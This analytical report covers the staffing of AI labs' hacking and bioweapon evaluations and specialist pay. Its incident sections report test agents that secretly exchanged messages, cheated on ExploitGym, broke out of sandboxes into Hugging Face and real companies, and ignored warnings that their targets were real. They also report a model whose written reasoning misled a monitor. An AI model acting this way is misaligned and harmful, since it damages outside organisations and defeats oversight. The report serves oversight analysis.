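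Someone also has to make sure that each task can be solved. OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Before July 2026, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools, rarely gave up on these 198. In July, agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198, which made up only 22% of the test. An agent with no legitimate way to finish a task seems more likely to try something its testers didn't intend.

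Confirming that a task is solvable generally means solving it. If a specialist needed two days for each of the 198, checking them all would take one person more than a year and a half of working time. A company could drop the unsolved tasks instead, but it would lose the ones most likely to show that a new model is much better than the last.

### Checking what a model claims to have done

When a model reports a vulnerability, it may have found a serious flaw, a harmless bug or nothing at all. A specialist reproduces the fault on a clean copy of the program, works out whether an outsider could reach it, and finds out whether the program's owner already knows. A program that crashes has a bug, but attackers often can't exploit it.

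Specialists also need to check successful attacks, because the model may have been lucky. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in 30 attempts 96% of the time. That figure is a fair measure of the danger if a real attacker could also try 30 times unnoticed. But if a real operation had five steps, each with the same one-in-ten chance, and defenders would stop it after any failure, the chance of completing it would be 1 in 100,000. Specialists have to decide which situation the test resembles more.

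The model may also have cheated. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw by itself, but OpenAI found that most of the agents involved in July already had the right flag through cheating. Unlike the published version of the test, OpenAI's internal version did not check that the model used the intended flaw, so cheating and a real exploit would have earned the same score. Someone would have had to read the run records to tell them apart.

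Once staff confirm a flaw, they report it to whoever can fix it. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, which OpenAI used to supply its tests with software. They told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the next day, and OpenAI later helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the fixes. Within days of the first report, agents had exploited another unknown flaw in the same product.

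Advising on release can include judging outsiders' findings. When Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's staff ran the same tasks on weaker models to see whether the bypass gave anyone a new ability. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Scoring the first requires a comparison like the one Anthropic's staff made, and scoring the second and third requires someone who knows how real attacks work.

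### A simulated water plant

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a summer 2025 project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders copy a particular attacker or attack to see whether their defences would detect or stop it. PNNL operates a detailed model of a water treatment plant for the government's cybersecurity agency. The model combines computers with simulated physical equipment.

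PNNL researchers built a scaffold that turned plain English instructions into long sequences of attack steps, and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4. They estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If defenders can repeat an attack that quickly, they can change one defence, run the attack again and see whether the change helped.

The estimate is PNNL's own, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe a human team doing the same task for comparison. It's also unclear whether the three hours include any time spent building the scaffold. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude replaced it with another known technique. Anthropic took this as a sign of resourcefulness. That may well be right, but a single run can't show how often the model would do this.

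The project is also weaker evidence for in-house teams than its place on the Frontier Red Team's site suggests. Anthropic supplied the model, and PNNL supplied the plant and expertise and led the work. Anthropic acknowledged that neither could have done the experiment alone. Few AI companies are likely to build a water plant to test a model, so even a large permanent team will need partners for targets like this.

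### Why the job grew

During 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges, according to Anthropic's red-team site. By June 2026 the company claimed that Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than "all but the most skilled human security experts". Anthropic was judging its own product, but OpenAI's decision in September to place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level is consistent with the claim.

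Recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cover how models behave as well as how skilled they are. In tests reported in August, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to ComplexDiscovery. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source project. The attack failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that AISI later told the model repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, but it often acknowledged the risk and carried on. When Anthropic replayed the run many times from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the original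 attempt probably wasn't a fluke.

Any competent specialist can tell whether an attack makes sense when the model is much weaker than its testers, but fewer people can judge the output of a model that is better than most specialists. Such a model can also report flaws much faster than anyone can check them. Testing it becomes hazardous, because the test environment has to contain an attacker that may be more skilled than the people who built the environment.

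In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It then planned a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses and promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers.

Models can take over some, but not all, of the checking. Anthropic tested whether its automated monitors, which read records of a model's work after the fact, would have caught an earlier Mythos 5 attack. They missed it because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the systems under attack as simulated. People can make a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic's staff attributed the attack largely to the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs.

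### Tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. OpenAI's staff ran the worst of these tests themselves.

Agents in OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. They let hacking tests resume on 7 July, and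 agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and a day later staff connected it to the attack. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it hadn't been running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

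Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, ran the tests in which the other companies' models got out of the test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic counted four incidents, the earliest in January 2026, involving seven runs lasting 10 to 34 hours each. In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful code written by Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

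In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during security tests run by Irregular. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Meta and OpenAI had similar incidents, and OpenAI's was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular said one cause was human error. It had invented a company name for a test without realising that the name matched a real web address, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

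| Developer | Who set up the test | Who was watching | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Its own staff | Its security team, through network alerts; nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Its own alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Apparently nobody in real time; Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards | Its own search of past tests, begun two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
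| Google | Irregular | Not disclosed | Irregular told it in late July |
| Meta | Irregular | Not disclosed | Irregular told it in late July |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular regarded the breaches at all four companies as a single issue and told each of them in late July. Anthropic, however, says it found the problem itself and notified Irregular on 27 July. The public learned of Google's case only on 18 September. Google had considered disclosure unnecessary because the model stopped, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. The Record noted that Irregular's own account didn't give a total, so the full number of incidents is unknown.

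### Whether permanent experts prevent such failures

Employing specialists was not enough to prevent the failures at OpenAI. The company ran the test on its own systems, and its own responders traced the June alert to the right test two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act is harder to blame on a lack of expertise.

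OpenAI's staff may have let the run continue on 27 June because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere on the network can look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it did admit to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of the activity in May. A former employee had complained the year before that safety procedures at OpenAI were siloed, and this looks like an example.

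The independent report on the attack doesn't settle the question, because it starts after the decision to keep the run going. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

The lapses in the partner-run tests probably didn't come from a lack of skill. Irregular specialises in this work, and Anthropic had employed its own security researchers since at least early 2025. Either company could have checked the internet connection before the tests began, and Anthropic listed this among the precautions that both had neglected. When two expert teams share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the test environment is isolated.

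The best evidence for permanent staff comes from comparing tests run by Anthropic's own staff with those run by Irregular. After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over its staff's recent tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It later scanned about 481 million records, including all of the Frontier Red Team's, and found no further incidents as serious as the four in Irregular's tests.

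The comparison has weaknesses, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the check of internal tests also found configuration mistakes that models had exploited. None led to a break-in elsewhere, but that may partly have been luck. Anthropic also hasn't published how many hacking tests its staff ran compared with Irregular, so outsiders can't compare failure rates.

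The incidents were also too rare for people to find by reading. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. Staff reading a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. One person spending ten minutes on each run would need about 13 years to read them all. Hiring more specialists would help less than having software read every run and specialists investigate what it flags.

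Permanent staff did seem to help once they knew what to look for. Anthropic's team started its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. But it started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a failure of its own. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, a US congressman who had questioned Anthropic pointed out that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident supports his point, because it took place in January and Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR.

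### What the companies changed

In April 2026, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic made its best-known staffing change by moving about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. They came from product teams rather than offensive security. Some researchers also left their usual work to help with safeguards and security. The company was worried that attackers would target its models and that its own agents were becoming harder to control. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer, so the reinforcement was mostly temporary. Anthropic admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

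After July, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Testers have to verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems the model may attack, and monitor the run live. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Anthropic has resumed both kinds of testing under these rules.

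Each of the new rules creates work for someone with security experience. Software can confirm that a connection is closed, but it often takes a specialist to decide whether a task is solvable or whether a model has strayed outside its permitted targets. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Hacking tests could easily have the same problem if the people reviewing alerts are tired or have too many to review.

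OpenAI said that it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but it didn't say how many or for how long. It now requires monitoring of its agents' reasoning in any test or training run that gives its stronger models tools. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to stop the run under this rule, if the monitor had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond and who may approve a restart.

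Google said only that it had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedures. Irregular reported that it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards. It isn't clear what Meta changed, or whether Meta or Google moved anyone to security work.

Keeping one person available to answer alerts at any hour also takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. Holidays and illness raise that number. OpenAI's rule involves safety, security and research teams, so it would take at least 15 people if each team provided this cover. Companies can reduce the number by letting people answer from home at night, but whoever answers has half an hour to judge whether an agent in a hacking test is following its instructions or has begun to attack someone outside the test.

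## The small pool of qualified people

A developer needs applicants with skills that people usually acquire in separate careers, whether it wants 15 people on call or one weapons chemist. The ideal recruit has years of experience in a specialism, knows enough about machine learning to test a model well, and will keep much of the work confidential. Some jobs also require a security clearance.

### What employers ask for

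Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), dated 28 April, is one of the most demanding advertisements. The company wanted at least five to eight years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, and some knowledge of radiological weapons. The duties were broader than press coverage in March had suggested. As well as writing rules, the new employee would design tests of the models, review suspicious traffic and respond to urgent cases.

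OpenAI wanted its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also wanted someone who could manage a programme, work with engineers, and tell legitimate research from content that could enable harm.

OpenAI wanted its *Model Policy Manager* for chemical and biological risks to have strong scientific expertise and "extensive experience" of writing and enforcing rules for machine-learning models. Very few people can have that experience, because AI companies have employed people to write such rules for only a few years. An applicant with both qualifications probably already works for a competitor.

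The people who run experiments on models need more engineering skill. In its 2025 job posting *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, Anthropic asked for an advanced biology degree or substantial research experience, along with the ability to write clean Python and familiarity with language models. It expected the team to be "an unusual combination of backgrounds" and urged people who fitted none of its examples to apply anyway. For its hacking research, Anthropic wants deep security expertise, experience of research on AI agents, and the discretion that sensitive projects require.

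The companies seem to want clearances mainly for policy jobs. Applicants for Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* must have a top-secret clearance that covers restricted intelligence, or have had one in the past two years. People get these clearances through work for the government or its contractors, so almost nobody else can apply. For Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), which involves no programming, a lower clearance or eligibility for one is an advantage but not a requirement. Testers without a clearance can do most of their work, but they can't see secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 came partly from restrictions on information.

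### Where specialists train

Anthropic's advertisement for a chemical-weapons job lists places it hopes to recruit from, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency, national laboratories and defence contractors. OpenAI seeks people from biodefence and public health security. For its cyber policy job, Anthropic values experience at agencies such as the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command. Governments pay for much of the training these people receive, directly or through contracts.

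In the United States, biologists need government approval and a suitable laboratory to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported refusing access to 18 people in 2024. This vetting probably limits the supply of specialists less than the length of their training does.

Somebody who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 and then worked in chemical-weapons defence would reach Anthropic's figure of five years' experience in 2036 and its figure of eight years in 2039, while developers release new models every few months. Training more people at once would require more specialised laboratories and more experienced scientists to supervise them, and AI companies want to hire those same scientists.

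Laboratory experience may become quicker to get. *Risky Business*, a study of AI and biology by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training. The same change would help attackers. It might also produce biologists who have seldom watched their own experiments fail and so know less about where a novice would get stuck, which is what a company most needs them to judge.

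### How many people qualify

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people qualified for these jobs. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. But many of them wouldn't want to work for an AI company or couldn't test a model, and some qualified people, such as weapons chemists, may never have handled a virus. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a few hundred world-leading specialists, but those are the people whose expertise a dangerous model would replace, and the company doesn't need all its biologists to be that good.

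Even a large profession can yield few candidates when a job combines several requirements. Suppose that one in ten specialists can test AI models well, half would consider working for an AI company, and half could live where the job is. If these three traits are unrelated, every 1,000 specialists yield 25 candidates. Without the requirement for AI skills, they would yield 250.

Job openings are easier to count than qualified candidates. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found that Anthropic had 32 openings in July for jobs preventing particular harms, though those harms included financial scams as well as weapons. Axios also wrote that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government", but gave no figures on how many people had moved.

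### Who has moved

Some of the best-documented moves are between AI companies. When Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Tang presented the move as part of the "talent wars" among large technology companies. Scandinaro had worked on AI safety in general, so his move is weak evidence about the supply of biologists, but it shows how a company can fill a post without adding anyone to the field. He probably brought useful experience of how a rival organises its safety work, but Anthropic lost an experienced person.

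In February 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at Scale AI, which provides data and tests to AI companies, and was first author of a study of whether language models help novices with computer-based biology tasks. The study also involved researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and SecureBio. Zhang has been a research program manager at OpenAI since June, according to the Hindustan Times. It is unclear from the job title how much of the work concerns biological risk.

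Some people who leave government take their experience to research organizations instead of companies. Steph Guerra, now on the AI and biology team at RAND, described her career in a RAND podcast (2026). After a doctorate in cancer research, she took a policy job in the federal government, then switched to biosecurity when the COVID-19 pandemic began about six months later. She later worked in the White House science office and at NIST, the US standards agency, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national-security dangers.

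Guerra's career also suggests that the pool is more open than the advertisements imply. Guerra, a cancer biologist, became a biosecurity specialist within a few years by working on the subject rather than retraining in a weapons laboratory. But three careers are too few to show how often people make such moves, and journalists tend to notice senior people.

### Getting more from the same experts

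The most common remedy is to split the work between specialists and engineers. Anthropic once advertised a biosecurity job in two versions, one for biologists who knew some programming and one for engineers interested in biosecurity. Heaton thought building the Frontier Red Team's tests was the best job in the world for "generalist engineers who are also interested in AI". Google DeepMind sought engineers, under the title *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, to run the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests it uses when deciding whether to release a model.

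Engineers can't replace the specialists entirely. OpenAI required no training in biology or chemistry for its *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role, although the researcher would be responsible for the scientific validity of the tests. That can work if a biologist checks the questions and the scoring. If there are ten engineers for every biologist, the checks become a bottleneck, and the biologist's blind spots affect every test.

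Google DeepMind has also been recruiting these specialists. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a full-time post for a principal virologist at the company, with a closing date of 28 August 2026. A summary that the site labels as AI-generated describes the job as testing models against biological threats and shaping safeguards. Effective Altruism also listed a senior virologist post at the company. These advertisements are better evidence of an in-house domain team than anything in Google's safety framework, though they don't show whether the company filled the jobs.

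Outside experts can also help part-time. OpenAI offers a $50,000 bounty to vetted people who try to break its biological safeguards. The permanent specialist reviews applications, invites known experts, and makes the final biological-risk assessment before OpenAI pays the bounty. A virologist can therefore contribute a few evenings without leaving a university job. The company still needs an employee who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. Inviting known experts may also bring in the same few people who already advise its competitors.

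Expert knowledge reaches the most developers when somebody turns it into a test that others can run. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in their model documentation or risk frameworks. SecureBio licenses tests to several developers and has supplied lists of dangerous topics that helped developers filter their training data. Meta and xAI can therefore use virologists' knowledge without employing a virologist, though the citations don't show whether they employ any.

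If SecureBio's virologists overlooked a danger, the five companies that share their tests could all miss it. The tests also become too easy as models improve, and replacing them takes more of the experts' time.

Fellowships and residencies add people more slowly. RAND advertised a research residency in emerging technology and security on the same job site in 2026. Such a programme could let a young biologist learn about AI, or an engineer learn about biosecurity, without committing to a new career. But its graduates would still lack the years of specialist practice the senior jobs require, and each would need an experienced supervisor.

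### Is hacking expertise easier to find?

People can learn to hack legally at home and prove their ability publicly, either in competitions or through the bounties many companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic counts success in either as an advantage when hiring hacking researchers, and sets no minimum years of experience. Nobody can practise chemical-weapons defence that way. Security researchers also work with software already, so they have less to learn than chemical-weapons specialists before they can test a model.

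Companies recruit for some of this work without requiring a security background. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* builds defences against hackers who misuse its models. OpenAI asked for experience in deep learning for the job and listed knowledge of cybersecurity as "nice to have". Google DeepMind also lists experience of detecting and responding to attacks as only a preferred qualification for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*. These engineers build safeguards, though, and wouldn't necessarily be able to judge whether a model's attack on a hardened browser was real.

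The pool of qualified people is probably larger for security than for biology or chemistry, but without a count for any of these fields, this is a guess based on how people train. More employers also compete for each security recruit, because banks, governments and software companies all need security staff. Anthropic offered its hacking researchers up to $850,000 a year, compared with $340,000 for its biosecurity scientist, which suggests that good hacking researchers are not plentiful. Security's advantage in numbers may also shrink at the highest skill levels, since few people can check the work of a model that hacks better than most specialists.

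### Too few people, or too few at the salary offered

An employer may be unable to fill a job because too few people are qualified or because too few qualified people will accept the salary, and the two problems call for different remedies. Suppose there are 50 jobs and 80 qualified people, of whom only 30 will work for the current salary. Higher pay could fill every job. If there are only 40 qualified people, at least 10 jobs stay empty at any salary, and pay determines which employers have those vacancies.

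Some evidence suggests that there are too few qualified people. Anthropic posted the biosecurity job on 22 January 2025 and hoped that people could start by May, but the listing on its page at another job site stayed up until 4 August. In that time, the bottom of the advertised salary range rose from $280,000 to $315,000. An earlier listing shows that Anthropic had advertised the chemical-weapons job by 13 January 2026, and a copy dated 28 April still described the same kind of candidate. But a company can use one advertisement to make several hires, and job sites sometimes put a new date on an old listing, so neither case proves that Anthropic struggled to find anyone.

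However, Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tripled its AI team's headcount in 2025 while the companies were hiring, so it could still find suitable people. They don't give the team's starting size, and the new staff included engineers and policy specialists as well as virologists. Public bodies compete for engineers too. The UK AI Security Institute's advertisement for a senior software engineer on its chemical and biological team was three months old when the Opportunities Board listed it beside the DeepMind job.

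*AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biosecurity has money and a clear plan but lacks people who can take on and run a large project by themselves. It also suggests that AI draws people away from biosecurity because it offers higher status and better careers. This is one person's impression from conversations in the field. If it's right, higher salaries for virologists wouldn't solve the problem, because many excellent virologists have never run a large project.

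How severe the shortage looks also depends on what employers require. Anthropic preferred a doctorate for a chemical-weapons specialist, but its stated minimum was a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. A company can fill a vacancy sooner by accepting less experience, but it risks hiring somebody who misreads an ambiguous result. It can avoid that compromise by paying more. For the next several years, however, many of the experienced chemists and virologists it attracts will come from other employers who also need them, because people drawn into training by the salary in 2026 won't have the experience until the mid-2030s.

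## Pay differences between companies, governments and nonprofits

Governments and nonprofits employ or hope to recruit many of these experienced specialists, but they generally pay less than AI companies. The salary gap seems to be much smaller for chemists and biologists than for hackers.

### What the advertisements offer

Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements. Cyber Daily reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was offering $245,000 to $285,000 for a chemical-weapons policy manager, and OpenAI up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI offered its next head of preparedness $555,000 plus equity, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025).

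The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay by level. Its *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, an open invitation to apply to the group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, offers £65,000 to £145,000. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says nobody below the senior leadership can earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000). The last column of the table compares the top of each range with that limit.

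| Employer and job | Date | Annual salary | Top salary as a multiple of AISI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives | March 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, biosecurity scientist | 2025 | Up to $340,000 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | March 2026 | Up to $455,000 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000, plus equity | 2.8 |
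| Anthropic, hacking researcher | 2026 | Up to $850,000 | 4.4 |
| AISI, red team, all levels | July 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | 1.0 |
| US government, most civil service jobs | 2025 | Up to $195,200 | 1.0 |

The table shows what employers offered to people they hadn't yet hired, and many recruits will get less than the top of the range.

AISI's pay seems to vary much more with seniority than with field. The salary in *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated AISI advertisement on Tech Nation, starts at £65,000, as does the red team's. Anthropic, by contrast, offers a hacking researcher up to two and a half times as much as a biosecurity scientist. If salary alone decided where people worked, AISI would therefore lose its security researchers before its biologists. A security researcher at the top of AISI's pay range could earn more than four times as much at Anthropic,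 while a biologist could earn less than twice as much.

The companies seem to pay more for engineering skill than for knowledge of weapons. OpenAI's research job, which didn't require training in biology or chemistry, had a top salary 60% higher than that of Anthropic's chemical-weapons job. So the multimillion-dollar offers that newspapers report for AI researchers are a poor guide to how much pay a weapons chemist gives up by staying in government.

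### One comparison worked through

The top salary for OpenAI's biology and chemistry job is $455,000 a year, which is $260,000 more than the $195,000 top salary on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) red team. The AISI figure combines a "base salary" of £74,605 (about $100,000) and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The allowance is ordinary pay. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the term is civil service terminology and staff can spend the money as they like. Leaving it out would make OpenAI's pay look four and a half times as high as AISI's.

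AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600. Including that, the British package is worth about $224,000, and OpenAI's salary is twice that. This is the comparison most favourable to AISI, because it counts no retirement contributions from OpenAI. It also leaves out differences in tax, rent and health care costs, which could move the result either way.

AISI asked applicants for its security research job to be able to stay for at least 24 months. The person in this example would give up $520,000 in salary over that time. A chemist who took a job at AISI's highest salary instead of Anthropic's policy job would give up $100,000 to $180,000. The chemist might qualify only for AISI's middle level, which pays £105,000 to £115,000, and the difference would then be roughly $90,000 to $144,000 a year.

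Unlike a company, AISI can give its staff early access to several companies' models and let them pursue research without pressure to support a product.

### Equity

Equity is harder to compare because its value depends on when the employee joined. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake bought at the earlier price would be worth about $2.25 million, before dilution from new shares. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who cofounded AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic. After joining the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right.

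Few specialists hired in 2026 can expect similar gains, because Anthropic would have to be worth about $200 trillion for its shares to rise as much again. Equity probably does more to keep early employees from leaving than to attract new ones. It also gives the employees who hold it a personal stake in the company's success, which could influence their judgment. Governments and nonprofits have no shares to offer, so they could match a company's salary and still offer less in total.

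### Why public employers don't match the offers

Pay at AISI depends on level, just as British civil service pay depends on grade. Base pay rises from £39,850 at the lowest advertised level to £74,605 at the second highest, and is the same at the highest. The technical allowance makes up 39% of the lowest total salary on the scale and 49% of the highest.

The allowance is an exemption from the normal rules. AISI says the red team's jobs fall outside the pay framework for government technologists because they require deep technical expertise in the safety, robustness and design of advanced AI. That reason fits a machine-learning researcher well. It would be harder to apply to someone who had studied nerve agents for ten years and never trained a model, though that person may be just as hard to replace.

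The allowance also seems to have shrunk as the civil service's base pay rose. In the undated advertisement for security researchers, base pay at the lowest level is £35,720, which is £4,130 less than in the red team's advertisement, but the total is the same, at £65,000 to £75,000. If the undated advertisement is older, as seems likely, AISI raised the base and cut the allowance by the same amount. Staff at that level would have gained about £1,200 a year in pension contributions but no extra pay.

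The General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal civil servants, has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Moving up the steps depends mainly on time served, and going from the first to the tenth normally takes 18 years. Federal law also caps salaries on the scale, at $195,200 in 2025. That is almost exactly AISI's ceiling, and about $50,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range for the chemical-weapons job. A manager would need an exemption to match Anthropic's offer to an experienced chemist.

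In 2014 Congress granted one such exemption, allowing the Department of Homeland Security to set up a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff with salaries above the usual cap. The department began using it about seven years later, in November 2021. Anthropic, by comparison, raised the minimum salary for its biosecurity job by $35,000 in less than seven months. If each exemption took years to set up, government pay would always be based on outdated market rates.

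Even without a pay cap, budgets would limit how many people government institutes could pay at company rates. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, was to get about $10 million in 2026. That would cover 22 people at the pay OpenAI offers for biology and chemistry jobs, with nothing left for computing, offices or other staff. Paying all of AISI's roughly 100 employees that much would cost about £34 million a year, around half of the annual budget of about £66 million given in Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. AISI could therefore raise pay considerably for a few specialists if the government let it.

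Security checks can slow hiring and rule out some candidates. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, and not every job requires national security vetting. For jobs that do, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A foreign biologist who came for two years would normally become eligible for the lower levels around the time they planned to leave.

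Nonprofits such as SecureBio and RAND don't have to follow a civil service pay scale. US tax law forbids charities from overpaying the people who control them, but it lets them use salaries at commercial companies as evidence of what is reasonable. Their main limit is income, which often comes from grants and contracts. A nonprofit that doubled a virologist's salary might have to employ one virologist instead of two, and might have to cut the salary again when the grant ended.

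### Whether companies drain the public side

Higher pay at companies doesn't prove that they are taking specialists from governments and nonprofits. That would require data on how many people leave, their expertise, where they go, and whether they would have left anyway. Suppose a public laboratory loses 15 people in a year, 5 of them to AI companies, and hires 3 people from those companies. Its net loss to AI companies is 2 people. But if the 5 who left were virologists and the 3 who joined were engineers, the laboratory would be much worse off than if it had lost only 2 virologists.

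Most of the moves that have attracted attention involve people who are not biologists or security researchers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, joined Anthropic to lead its international affairs. In a letter, the chair of the House of Commons science committee expressed concern that he had taken "a global lobbying role". Clifford's move is relevant to how much influence companies have over government, but it provides little evidence about the supply of scientists.

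The AI Security Institute (AISI) has lost senior researchers. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The institute still listed Irving as chief scientist in June 2026. The careers page doesn't mention where either of them went, so their departures aren't evidence that companies hired them away. Both were also AI researchers rather than biosecurity or cyber specialists.

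People have also moved from AI companies to government, including several of AISI's leaders. Jade Leung led a governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. The government promoted her to vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving and Chris Summerfield, who was research director in June, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard.

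The Star reported that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". A public body can therefore attract people for much less money. But reporters who visit AISI meet only the people who accepted its offers, and the same article describes recruiting as a challenge. Even if enough AI researchers will accept lower pay, enough weapons chemists may not.

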